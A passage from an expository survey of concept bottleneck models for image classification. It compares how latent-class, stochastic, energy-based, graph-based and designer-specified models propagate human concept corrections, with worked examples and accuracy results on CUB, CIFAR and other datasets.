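Corrections improved the ECBM's concept predictions but helped its class predictions less. When Xu and colleagues supplied increasing shares of the true concepts on CUB, CelebA and a dataset of 50 animal classes, the ECBM had the best concept accuracy throughout, but its class accuracy was below that of both the plain CBM and a CEM trained with RandInt. They attribute the gap in class accuracy to the other models' strict bottleneck. The ECBM's class energy connects the image to the label without passing through the concepts, so correcting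 a concept does not change it. Removing this path lowered the class accuracy on CUB from 81.2% to 72.6%, below the plain CBM's 75.9%. Much of the ECBM's class accuracy therefore came from this path, which explains why correcting the concepts had a limited effect.

### A hidden class

Earrings and necklaces often appear together, although wearing one does not cause a person to wear the other. In Park's example, both are signs of dressing up. Among people who have dressed up, earrings provide no further information about a necklace. The latent class CBM (LC-CBM) builds on this idea. It assumes that each image belongs to one of $K$ hidden classes and that the concepts are independent within a class:

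$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{z=1}^{K} \pi_z(x) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_{zi}(x)^{c_i}\,\big(1 - p_{zi}(x)\big)^{1 - c_i}.$$

Here $\pi_z(x)$ is the probability that the image belongs to hidden class $z$, and $p_{zi}(x)$ is the probability of concept $i$ given that class. The hidden classes are unnamed and separate from the task's labels. The model learns them from the concept labels during training.

A correction changes only the class weights. The model multiplies each weight by the probability that the class gave to the person's answer, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

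$$\pi_z(x, c_S) \propto \pi_z(x) \prod_{i \in S} p_{zi}(x)^{c_i}\,\big(1 - p_{zi}(x)\big)^{1 - c_i}.$$

Suppose that a photograph has a 0.4 probability of belonging to a class of mostly yellow birds, in which the primary colour and the crown each have a 0.9 chance of being yellow. In the only other class, each chance is 0.1. The probability of a yellow crown is then $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. Confirming that the primary colour is yellow changes the class probabilities to 0.86 and 0.14, which raises the probability of a yellow crown to 0.79. This result is exact under the model and requires no sampling or search. If the model had already been nearly certain of the primary colour, confirming it would have changed almost nothing.

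In the model Park trained on CUB, one hidden class contained Brewer's and rusty blackbirds, an American crow and a groove-billed ani. These birds belong to different families, but all are uniformly black. A person can therefore find the typical appearance that links two concepts, although they have to infer it from the members of the class.

Modelling dependence could in principle create a new route for leakage. To test this, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images so they no longer carried information about the task. The LC-CBM's accuracy then fell to about chance on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The SCBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 5%, slightly above the 1% expected by chance.

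### How far the corrections went

Park ran four of the models with the same encoders and corrected the most uncertain concept first, the one with a probability closest to 0.5. After five corrections on CUB, accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 76.8% for the hard CBM, from 69.9% to 87.5% for the SCBM, and from 72.4% to 96.9% for the LC-CBM. The table gives the accuracy in per cent before corrections, then the average over the whole sequence of corrections.

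| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3 → 96.0 | 68.8 → 81.9 | 38.0 → 45.2 |
| SCBM, image-dependent | 69.9 → 98.0 | 70.9 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 48.5 |
| ECBM | 69.7 → 86.3 | 71.6 → 75.3 | 37.6 → 33.3 |
| LC-CBM | 72.4 → 99.3 | 71.5 → 84.5 | 40.0 → 51.0 |

Correcting the ECBM's concepts lowered its average accuracy on CIFAR-100. The SCBM's accuracy also dropped after the first few corrections on both CIFAR datasets. Park attributes this drop to the confidence-region rule, which moves a logit furthest when the model is most uncertain about it and shifts the other concepts with it.

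The LC-CBM's lead is partly due to how Park trained it. Its loss includes an extra term that trains the task predictor on true concept values, the kind of input the predictor receives after corrections. Park also compared the models on CIFAR-10 with and without this term. With the term, the averages were 82.9% for the hard CBM, 84.0% for the SCBM and 84.5% for the LC-CBM, compared with 81.9%, 83.0% and 82.7% without it. So on this dataset, modelling dependence added about one percentage point, and the hidden classes had little or no advantage over the Gaussian.

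CUB also suits hidden classes unusually well. Park considered up to 200 of them, so the model can use one for each species' set of concept labels. It could not do this with a dataset in which birds of the same species had different labels.

Hidden classes can also replace the separate probabilities in a CEM. This raised the CEM's average accuracy under corrections from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB and from 79.1% to 87.2% on CIFAR-10, though Park had again trained the CEM without RandInt.

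The models differ greatly in how much computation they need. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as a hard CBM to predict the CUB test set, while the SCBM took about the same time as the hard CBM. The SCBM is much slower than the hard CBM at processing corrections, because it has to solve an optimisation problem for each image. With 100 concepts, Park measured 673 milliseconds for the SCBM to process ten corrections on each of 512 images, compared with 1.1 for the LC-CBM and 0.8 for the hard CBM. With 900 concepts, the times were 1,189, 2.8 and 1.7 milliseconds. The SCBM still averages only a few milliseconds per image, too little for a person correcting one photograph to notice. Its size is a bigger obstacle, because a covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of concepts. Predicting one for each image took 104 million parameters at 900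 concepts, against 231,000 for the hard CBM.

### When a correlation misleads

The main objection to all these models is that a correlation between two concepts is not in itself a reason to revise one when the other is corrected. The two may occur together because of how someone collected the photographs, and the models will still carry a correction from one to the other as readily as between any other correlated concepts.

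Suppose the model uses the means and covariance of the worked example, but earrings and necklaces are unrelated in the photographs it later receives. For one group of people, it gives a necklace a probability of 0.40, and 40% of them do wear one. Confirming that they wear earrings raises this probability to 0.77, so the model predicts a necklace for everyone in the group and is wrong about 60% of them. A plain CBM would have stayed at 0.40, predicted no necklace, and been wrong about 40%.

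A false link does less harm when the image gives clear evidence. If a photograph shows a bare neck and the necklace's mean logit is −4, the same correction raises it only to −2.4, a probability of 0.08. False links do the most harm when the model is unsure, which is also when true links are most useful.

The SCBM's penalty on the inverse covariance matrix offers some protection against spurious dependencies. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which adds unnamed variables to the same Gaussian, describes the penalty as a way to reduce overfitting to them. The penalty can remove weak links that arose by chance in the training sample, but it cannot identify a strong link that holds throughout the training data and fails elsewhere.

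Experiments have hardly tested this objection. All four groups ran their intervention experiments on test data with the same concept relations as the training data. Xu and colleagues also evaluated their model on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and test. The ECBM classified 58.4% of the birds correctly, compared with at most 51.8% for plain CBMs and 37.3% for a black-box network. But this shift breaks the link between background and species and leaves the relations between the concepts intact. Testing the objection would require changing which concepts occur together and then measuring whether corrections help or harm.

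Defenders of these models can reply that a correction does not need a causal link. Havasi and colleagues state that their model supports correcting a mistaken concept but not speculating about what would have happened had the concept been different. Someone who confirms that a bird has a yellow body wants to know what else is probably true of that bird. A correlation is good evidence for that if it holds among the birds in question and the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

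Modelling dependence improved calibration. Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It fell from 2.4 percentage points for the hard CBM to 1.9 for the image-dependent SCBM on CUB, and from 4.9 to 2.2 on CIFAR-10. They measured these errors before any correction, so the results don't show that the probabilities remain calibrated after the confidence-region rule has adjusted them.

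When the training data are representative, modeling the dependence between concepts can save substantial human effort. On CUB, five corrections raised the accuracy of Park's SCBM by about eleven percentage points more than that of the hard CBM. The choice of which concepts to correct matters about as much. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a selection policy that halved the task error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 in random order. In a smaller set of runs by Park on CUB, the SCBM reached 87.9% accuracy after five corrections to the most uncertain concepts, compared with 76.1% after five in random order. CUB's species-level labels probably exaggerate the saving from dependence, since one correction reveals more about the other concepts than it would in nature.

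The saving also depends on correct answers, since a mistake also spreads to related concepts. Park simulated a person who answers wrongly a fifth of the time. Average accuracy on CUB was then 83.0% for the hard CBM, 82.7% for the SCBM and 82.3% for the LC-CBM, so the advantage of modelling dependence disappeared. A second version of the LC-CBM allowed for errors when updating its class weights, so that an answer that conflicted with the others had little effect. It reached 93.7%. Allowing for errors in the same way raised the SCBM only to 84.0% and lowered the hard CBM's accuracy. The models had the exact error rate in the simulation, but users would have to estimate it in practice.

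## Passing activations along a learned concept graph

The models of dependence described so far use a probability distribution over the concepts to infer what a correction implies. A graph neural network links the concepts more directly, by mixing each concept's activation with those of its neighbours on a graph. It does this for every image, whether or not anyone has made a correction. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of the ECBM, built such a model in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their Graph CBM learns the graph's edges together with its other weights.

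### One layer of message passing

The Graph CBM first scores the concepts. If concept labels exist, a small trained network computes the scores from the output of a frozen image encoder. In the label-free version, a language model proposes the concepts, and each score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for the concept's description.

Each layer $l$ then updates the list of activations $a$. Its adjacency matrix $A^{(l)}$ holds a learned weight for each edge. The model adds 1 to every diagonal entry, so that each concept keeps a share of its own activation, and rescales the result by the total weight at each concept:

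$$S^{(l)} = D^{-1/2}\,(A^{(l)} + I)\,D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j (A^{(l)} + I)_{ij}.$$

The update is

$$a^{(l)} = \phi\big(S^{(l)} a^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad Z^{(l)} = \phi\big(S^{(l)}\,[a^{(l-1)} \odot Z^{(l-1)}]\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $Z$ holds one vector per concept, initially CLIP's vector for its description. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each vector by its concept's activation, so a weakly active concept contributes little. There are three layers, each with its own matrix, and every image passes through the same three matrices. The task predictor receives only the final activations, written $\tilde a$ below. Since $a^{(l)}$ does not depend on $Z$, the vectors affect the prediction only by influencing which edges the model learns.

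Take a photograph of a Wilson's warbler, a yellow bird with a black cap, and three concepts: "yellow primary colour", "yellow crown" and "short bill". Suppose that one edge of weight 1 joins the first two. Each of them then has a total weight of 2, and the matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table shows one layer's update, before the nonlinearity.

| | Yellow primary colour | Yellow crown | Short bill |
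|---|---|---|---|
| Initial activations | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After the update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Initial activations, crown corrected to 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After the update | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The encoder had given the concept "yellow crown" a low activation, and the update raised it to 0.5. A person then ruled out a yellow crown, but the update brought the activation back to 0.45.

That 0.45 is a pooled score for the two linked concepts. It cannot be the model's probability of a yellow crown, because the person has just specified whether the crown is yellow. Someone who reads the updated activations would conclude that the model is uncertain about the crown. The initial activations describe the crown correctly, but the task predictor never receives them. A plain CBM has only one list of activations, but anyone displaying "the concepts" in a Graph CBM has to choose between two.

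The probabilistic models that Park compared avoid this problem by keeping the corrected value fixed. A Graph CBM could do the same by resetting the crown to 0 after every layer. But if all three layers had the same edge, this correct answer about the crown would lower the primary colour from 0.9 to 0.45, 0.23 and finally 0.11, removing most of the evidence that the bird is yellow.

Message passing also adds no information about the image. Without the nonlinearity, a linear task predictor with weights $w$ would compute

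$$w \cdot (S a) = (S^\top w) \cdot a,$$

which is a weighted sum of the initial activations. In the example, weights of 3 and 1 on the two updated activations have the same effect as weights of 2 and 2 on the initial ones. The edge forces the linked concepts to share their influence on the class. This is a sensible constraint when two concepts are near-duplicates, as they often are in lists written by language models. It is a poor one when the difference between the concepts identifies the species, as it does for a yellow bird with a black cap.

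Positive edge weights can only pull activations together, so they cannot represent an exclusion, such as the one between entirely red and entirely black wings. With too many edges, the concepts also become indistinguishable. If edges of weight 1 joined all three concepts in the example, every activation would become 0.53 after one layer. Xu and colleagues observed this over-smoothing in dense graphs. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits over-smoothing by adding each layer's input back to its output. The model also builds a new graph for each image, with edges that can join several concepts at once, so the relations can differ between images.

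### Learning the edges

No dataset lists the true edges, so the training loss has to favour useful ones indirectly. In the label-free version it is

$$L_Y + \alpha\,(L_{\text{emb}} + L_{\text{act}}) + \beta \sum_l \sum_{i,j} \big|A^{(l)}_{ij}\big|.$$

$L_Y$ is the error on the task. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes weak edges towards zero. The two terms in the middle are contrastive losses, which reward the model for matching each image with its own concept graph rather than with those of other images. Let $v_i$ be the encoder's vector for image $i$, and $g_i$ the average of the concept vectors after the last layer. Then

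$$L_{\text{emb}} = -\log \sum_i \frac{e^{\text{sim}(v_i,\, g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(v_i,\, g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau = 0.3$. The loss is low when each $v_i$ is closer to its own $g_i$ than to those of the other images in the batch. $L_{\text{act}}$ has the same form but compares the updated activations $\tilde a_i$ with a learned projection of $v_i$ into a list of $k$ numbers.

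Xu and colleagues added these contrastive losses, which do not use class labels, because class labels can introduce spurious links between concepts. The task error still influences the edges, however. The contrastive losses also do not depend on what the concepts mean. $L_{\text{act}}$ rewards any list of activations that identifies the image, so in the label-free version no term requires the updated activation for "yellow crown" to be high for birds with yellow crowns.

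With concept labels, the loss omits $L_{\text{emb}}$ and adds an error term that compares the updated activations with the labels. This gives more reason to think that the updated activations describe their concepts. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in all their experiments with concept labels, so those models had no penalty on extra edges and their graphs were denser.

### Effects on accuracy

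Xu and colleagues added the graph to two existing label-free designs. The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) trains a concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores, and the post-hoc CBM (PCBM) trains only the final layer, using concept scores from an already trained network. On CUB, the graph raised the LF-CBM's accuracy from 73.90% to 75.59% and the PCBM's from 73.84% to 77.14%. The largest gain was on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, where the PCBM's accuracy rose from 79.01% to 89.25%. Most other gains were about one percentage point or less. On Places365, a large collection of scenes, the PCBM's accuracy rose from 55.16% to 55.25%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

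The models with a graph also have the contrastive losses, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the graph. A further experiment on the PCBM separates the two effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent on birds, skin lesions (the HAM10000 dataset) and everyday objects.

| PCBM | CUB | HAM10000 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a graph | 73.84 | 77.61 | 80.02 |
| Message passing only | 76.89 | 77.66 | 75.67 |
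| Message passing and contrastive losses | 77.14 | 78.50 | 80.86 |

Message passing accounts for nearly all of the gain on CUB. On the skin lesions it added almost nothing by itself, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points, which the contrastive losses restored. With only one of the two contrastive losses, the LF-CBM reached 65.10% or 62.87% on the skin lesions, both below the 66.76% of the model without a graph. Xu and colleagues explain that $L_{\text{emb}}$ alone makes the graph too dense and $L_{\text{act}}$ alone makes it too sparse. A learned graph can therefore reduce accuracy, and whether it helps depends on how the losses are balanced.

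When the models had concept labels, the graph also changed how accurately they predicted the concepts. Xu and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher activation than an image without it, which is 50% by chance. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs, and the chest data are X-rays.

| | CUB, label accuracy | CUB, concept AUC | AwA2, label accuracy | AwA2, concept AUC | Chest, label accuracy | Chest, concept AUC |
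|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 78.45 | 70.40 | 95.24 | 97.48 | 66.40 | 83.41 |
| Graph CBM | 80.03 | 68.33 | 95.34 | 97.05 | 66.82 | 83.20 |

On all three datasets, label predictions became more accurate and concept predictions less accurate. The changes were small on AwA2 and the X-rays, but on CUB the concept AUC fell by about two points. One possible explanation, as in the worked example, is that averaging two activations can help the classifier while blurring the difference between the concepts. Xu and colleagues reply that they designed the graph to improve label prediction and interventions, rather than concept prediction. The fall is still a drawback for a person who relies on the concepts to understand a prediction. When the graph was added to a CEM, label accuracy and concept AUC both rose on every dataset, by less than one point.

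### Corrections and corrupted concepts

In the intervention tests, models with a graph gained more accuracy than the same models without one. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the advantage was greatest when only a few concepts changed. With concept labels, the Graph CBM did better than the ECBM after a few corrections and about as well after all of them. It needs only one pass through the network, while the ECBM has to run a search.

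The label-free corrections were unlike those a person would make. With no true concept values to insert, Xu and colleagues used a procedure they call lazy intervention. For each class, they took the average concept scores of the correctly classified images, subtracted the average for the misclassified ones, and added the difference to the scores of every misclassified image of that class. The procedure therefore uses the image's true class, which the model is supposed to predict. Its success shows that a shift towards the right class propagates well through the graph, but not that a birder who corrects one crown colour would get a better prediction. In the tests with concept labels, the procedure changed only concepts that the model had got wrong, which is closer to an ordinary correction.

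Xu and colleagues also masked or distorted concepts in a label-free model of CUB. Accuracy fell less when the damaged concepts had neighbours on the graph than when they were isolated. The researchers suggest that intact neighbours restore the missing information. The smaller drop could also be due to redundancy, because a concept with a near-duplicate may matter little to the prediction even in a model with no graph.

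*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared whole models instead. Sui and colleagues replaced a growing share of the concept predictions with either 0.5 ("missing") or the opposite value ("flipped"), and averaged task accuracy across corruption levels from none to complete. Across CUB, blood-cell images and synthetic data, their Graph CBM averaged 60.62% with missing concepts and 18.61% with flipped ones, compared with 70.51% and 28.59% for a jointly trained plain CBM. Links may protect some concepts within a model, but the Graph CBM as a whole was more fragile than the plain one. Sui and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

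Their model, ReCBM, makes message passing depend on reliability. It estimates an uncertainty for each concept and moves a probability $p_j$ towards the value $q_j$ that its neighbours suggest:

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \delta\, r_j\, m_j\,(q_j - p_j).$$

Here $\delta$ is a learned step size. The factor $m_j$ grows with the amount of evidence from the neighbours, and $r_j$ is larger when concept $j$ is uncertain or differs sharply from well-supported neighbours. Neighbours that are uncertain or conflict with the rest count for less in $q_j$.

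This gating was essential. With half of the CUB concepts missing, ReCBM classified 67.31% of the birds correctly. Without relations it still reached 66.24%, but with relations and no gating it fell to 16.57%, because unrestricted message passing spread the uninformative values to the intact concepts. In the comparison above, the full model also averaged 73.72% with missing concepts and 57.64% with flipped ones, but it had an advantage because the test marked every corrupted concept as uncertain and the Graph CBM cannot use these marks.

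ReCBM does not guarantee that a correction will hold either. Even if a person marks their answer as certain, strong conflict with neighbouring concepts can change it.

### What an edge means

An edge in the Graph CBM means that, in at least one layer, one concept's updated activation includes a share of another's. It does not establish that one concept causes the other, which would require the assumptions behind causal graphs. Unlike a prescribed edge, it also does not show that a designer considered the link legitimate.

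The drawn graph combines the edges of all three layers, so it doesn't show exactly how activations travel. Suppose an edge between concepts 2 and 3 exists only in the first layer, and one between concepts 1 and 2 only in the third. The drawing shows a chain linking 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. Concept 3 can influence concept 1, because its activation reaches concept 2 in the first layer and concept 1 in the third. But concept 1 can't influence concept 3, because its activation doesn't reach concept 2 until the last layer.

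Many edges can also be removed without lowering accuracy. In the CUB model trained with concept labels, Xu and colleagues removed edges one at a time, restoring only those whose removal hurt performance. This cut the graph from 679 edges to 239, and accuracy rose slightly, from 80.03% to 80.40%. The smaller graph is easier to read, but someone reading the original could not have told which edges were unnecessary.

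Quite different graphs can give similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues replaced the learned graph with 50 pairs of closely related bird concepts suggested by ChatGPT. Accuracy was 77.69%, compared with 77.14% for the learned graph. They take this as evidence that the learned graph is about as good as a realistic one. But with scores this close, accuracy doesn't show which graph describes the birds better. A graph of 50 random pairs would be a useful comparison, because a similar score would suggest that the choice of pairs hardly matters.

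This difficulty is general. *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty* (Manenti, Zambon and Alippi, 2024) studies networks that learn a probability for each possible edge while learning to predict. It proves that a network can reach the lowest possible prediction error with the wrong edge probabilities. In one experiment with a known graph, every value of an edge parameter from 0.725 upwards gave statistically equivalent errors. A network could also encode the absence of a relation as an edge, as long as its other weights compensated. The proof does not directly cover the Graph CBM, which learns fixed edges rather than probabilities, but the Graph CBM's task loss also measures how good the predictions are, whichever edges produce them.

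The learned edges often look plausible. In the label-free bird model, one edge joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call". It links CLIP's scores for two phrases that mean nearly the same thing, and neither phrase describes anything visible in a photograph. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present the edge as a non-obvious correlation.

ReCBM gives its edges more specific meanings by keeping separate matrices for co-occurrence, implication and exclusion. It initializes its weights from how often each pair of concepts appears together in the training data, then adjusts them during training. Its strongest implication on CUB runs from "yellow forehead" to "bill shorter than head". A yellow forehead does not entail a short bill, although the implication may hold for most of the 200 species in the dataset. When $i$ implies $j$, ReCBM also counts the absence of $i$ as evidence against $j$, which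 logical implication does not justify.

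## Relations laid down by the designer

Quite different learned graphs can predict about equally well, so training gives little assurance that an edge reflects a real relation. A designer who already knows how the concepts relate can instead choose the edges before training. In the Concept Reasoning Model (CREAM) of Kalampalikis and colleagues, the designer lists which concepts may influence which classes and other concepts, and the network has no other connections between them.

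### Deleting connections with masks

An image network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a linear layer gives each concept its own share of them. In the simplest version, each concept $i$ gets a single number, its hidden input $z_i$. The designer supplies two binary adjacency matrices, $A_C$ for the edges between concepts and $A_Y$ for the edges from concepts to classes. The concept logits $\ell$ and the class scores $s$ are

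$$\ell = (W_C \odot A_C^\top)\, z + b_C, \qquad s = (W_Y \odot A_Y^\top)\, \hat c + b_Y,$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are learned. Here $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, so a 0 in the mask deletes the weight in that position and training cannot restore it. In versions with more layers, each layer has its own mask, and together the masks leave a path from an input to an output only where the designer's matrix has a 1.

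If "Clothes" may influence "Tops", the network computes "Tops" from the hidden inputs of both concepts. It doesn't compute any concept from the activations of other concepts.

A hierarchy puts a 1 in one direction only, and a correlation puts a 1 in both. An autoregressive chain also fits the scheme, with a 1 everywhere above the diagonal. Mutual exclusion needs a different device, because an edge cannot express it. The designer puts the competing concepts in a group $G$, with no edges between them, and the model applies a softmax within the group:

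$$\hat c_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The softmax makes the activations in a group add up to 1, so the model cannot give the same bird 0.7 for a red wing and 0.6 for a black wing. The softmax suits a group only if exactly one option is true for every input.

For the bird data, Kalampalikis and colleagues sorted the 112 concepts into 27 such groups. They linked colours with colours across body parts, patterns with patterns and so on, always in both directions because they did not know the direction of influence. For faces, they drew an arrow from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes" but none back. They do not claim that these arrows are causal, only that they limit what the model may use.

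### A garment, from image to class

The garment model has eight concepts in two exclusive groups. One group contains "Clothes" and "Goods", and the other contains "Tops", "Bottoms", "Dresses", "Outers", "Accessories" and "Shoes". A smaller version is enough to show the calculation. With the concepts in the order Clothes, Goods, Tops, Shoes and the classes in the order T-shirt, pullover, shirt, sneaker, the matrices are

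$$A_C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_Y = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Clothes" feeds "Tops", and "Tops" feeds three classes. Suppose that each concept gives its own hidden input a weight of 2 and its parent's a weight of 1, that every permitted class weight is 4, and that the constants are zero. The network receives a photograph of a crumpled pullover and computes these invented values:

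| | Clothes | Goods | Tops | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden input | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Logit | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Activation | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The logit for "Tops" is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.7$. The three tops each score $4 \times 0.43 = 1.7$, and the sneaker scores $4 \times 0.57 = 2.3$. A softmax over the classes gives the sneaker a probability of 0.38 and each top 0.21, so the model misclassifies the pullover as a sneaker.

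Recognising the garment as a top would not be enough to name it. The true value of "Tops" is 1 for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts alike, so even though a trained model would have different weights for the three classes, the same class would score highest for all of them. The three kinds of shoe also share one concept, so a classifier can get only one class right in each trio. Trousers, dresses, coats and bags each have their own concept, which brings the total to six classes out of ten and explains the 60% ceiling that Kalampalikis and colleagues measured with true concept values. A soft activation could in principle leak the missing distinction, but CREAM showed no such leakage on these garments.

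### Sending a correction down the graph

Suppose a person tells the model that the pullover is clothing. Replacing only the activation of "Clothes" would change nothing else, because the row for "Clothes" in $A_Y$ contains only zeros. The correction can affect the prediction only through "Tops", which depends on the hidden input of "Clothes", not its activation. CREAM therefore works backwards from the corrected value to the hidden input that would have produced it, then runs the network forward again.

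Say the corrected value $q$ is 0.95. The other logits in the exclusive group stay the same. If $T$ is the sum of their exponentials, here $e^{2.0} = 7.39$, the softmax returns $q$ when the logit of "Clothes" is

$$\ln\frac{qT}{1-q} = \ln\frac{0.95 \times 7.39}{0.05} = 4.94.$$

Dividing by the weight of 2 gives a new hidden input of 2.47 for "Clothes". The logit for "Tops" rises to $1.2 + 2.47 = 3.67$ and its activation to 0.84. The sneaker's probability falls to 0.02, and the three tops each have a probability of 0.33. In longer hierarchies, the procedure repeats at each level.

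Unlike a correction in the Graph CBM, this one persists, because the new hidden input reproduces the value that the person supplied. But a correction affects other concepts only in the direction of the arrows. If the person had confirmed "Tops" instead, the model would have adjusted the hidden input of "Tops" and left "Clothes" at 0.27. It would then describe the pullover as a top that is probably not clothing, because the matrix lets "Clothes" influence "Tops" but contains no rule that all tops are clothes.

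Working backwards requires a layer that the model can invert one concept at a time. Each concept may have only one hidden input, since many combinations of several inputs would give the same logit. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that allowing extra inputs generally improves accuracy a little. The layer must also be sparse. If it were fully connected, the model could solve for all the hidden inputs together, but running them forward would return the corrected list with every other concept unchanged.

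The procedure does not work with hard concepts, because many different logits round to the same activation of 1. With soft concepts, the corrected value has to stay below 1, because an activation of exactly 1 would need an infinite gap between the logits. CREAM's hidden inputs also cannot be negative. In the example, lowering "Clothes" to 0.05 would require a hidden input of −0.47, so the model uses 0 instead, which leaves "Clothes" at 0.12.

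In practice, task accuracy hardly changed when Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected "Clothes" and "Goods" in the garment models. It improved only once they began to correct concepts that feed directly into the classes, and they recommend correcting those instead. They attribute the small effect partly to the problems with inversion and partly to weak links between parents and children. Weak links are unsurprising, because the hidden input of "Tops" comes from the same image as that of "Clothes" and can carry the same evidence, and the training loss does not reward the model for relying on the parent.

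### Which corrections are worth making

A direct concept has an edge to at least one class, and an indirect concept influences the classes only through other concepts. If corrections don't propagate between concepts, only corrections to direct concepts can change the prediction. Groups of mutually exclusive concepts further reduce the number of concepts to check, because confirming one rules out the rest of its group.

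| Dataset | Concepts | Direct concepts | Exclusive groups | Useful group corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garments, without seasons | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Garments, with seasons | 11 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 112 | 27 | 27 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

About 20 group corrections raised accuracy on the birds as much as almost 90 individual ones. This is a large reduction, but it comes from knowing which concepts exclude each other. Koh and colleagues had already corrected bird concepts in groups without building any relations into the network. With the distinction between direct and indirect concepts, the user had to answer two fewer questions about garments, but no fewer about birds or faces.

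### Concepts at two levels

CREAM applies the same masks to every image. In a hierarchical bottleneck, the detailed concepts the model may use for each image depend on its decision about the broad concepts.

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, built an early model of this kind. The upper level compares the whole image with broad concepts, for which they used the names of the classes, such as "Arctic fox". The lower level cuts the image into 16 patches and compares each with detailed attributes. Both levels have switches that turn concepts on or off. If $Z^H_h$ is the switch for broad concept $h$, and $Z^L_{p,h,a}$ the switch for its attribute $a$ in patch $p$, the attribute counts only if

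$$\sum_h Z^H_h\, Z^L_{p,h,a} > 0.$$

An attribute therefore needs at least one active parent. Each level then makes its own class prediction.

Linking the levels raised the accuracy of the lower one from 59.6% to 73.2% on CUB and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet, but barely changed that of the upper one. Because the broad concepts are class names, the mask itself gives the lower level information about which classes are plausible, so the gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model recognises attributes better. Panousis and colleagues tested attribute recognition separately by comparing the active attributes with the labels for each CUB photograph. The overlap (the number of attributes in both sets divided by the number in at least one) rose from 10.4% to 17.6%, so most of the attributes still did not match.

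If the upper level misses the fox, the model also discards the fox's attributes, even if they are clear in the patches, unless another active concept shares them. Panousis and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping any broad concept with a probability above 5%. On CUB, this leaves half of the 200 species names active for an average photograph, which makes the model less likely to discard attributes but makes the explanation long.

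A designer can also link two levels through the training loss alone. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of concepts to predict a general class such as "dog" and another to predict the breed. Training penalises mismatched answers, such as "golden retriever" with "cat", and encourages both levels to use the same region of the image. The first set of concepts does not feed into the second, so an error about the general class cannot mask the evidence for the breed, but correcting a general concept also leaves the breed prediction unchanged.

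### Routing an image through a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) presents the Concept Flow Model (CFM), which arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. To classify a photograph of a cat, the model first uses concepts such as "fur texture" to separate animals from vehicles, then uses others, such as "pointed ears", at later branching points to narrow down the animals. An algorithm, rather than the designer, builds the tree by grouping classes whose images have similar CLIP vectors, and a language model names the branches. The tree then stays fixed while the concept weights are trained.

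At each node, a softmax over weighted concept activations divides the probability among the branches. The score of a class $y$ is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned constant $b_y$:

$$\text{score}(y) = b_y \prod_{(v \to u)\, \in\, \text{path}(y)} p_{v \to u}(x).$$

The table compares the CFM with LaBo (a flat CBM with concepts from a language model) and with a linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP vector. Accuracy is in per cent, with the average number of concepts used to predict a class in brackets.

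| Dataset | Linear classifier, no concepts | LaBo | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 90.9 (58) | 91.6 (7) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 71.0 (184) | 72.3 (55) |
| CUB | 71.7 | 65.1 (358) | 65.7 (109) |
| ImageNet | 73.0 | 72.9 (868) | 72.9 (339) |

The CFM matches the flat model with far fewer concepts per class. A person can read all seven concepts used for a CIFAR-10 class, but the 109 used for a bird are still too many to check.

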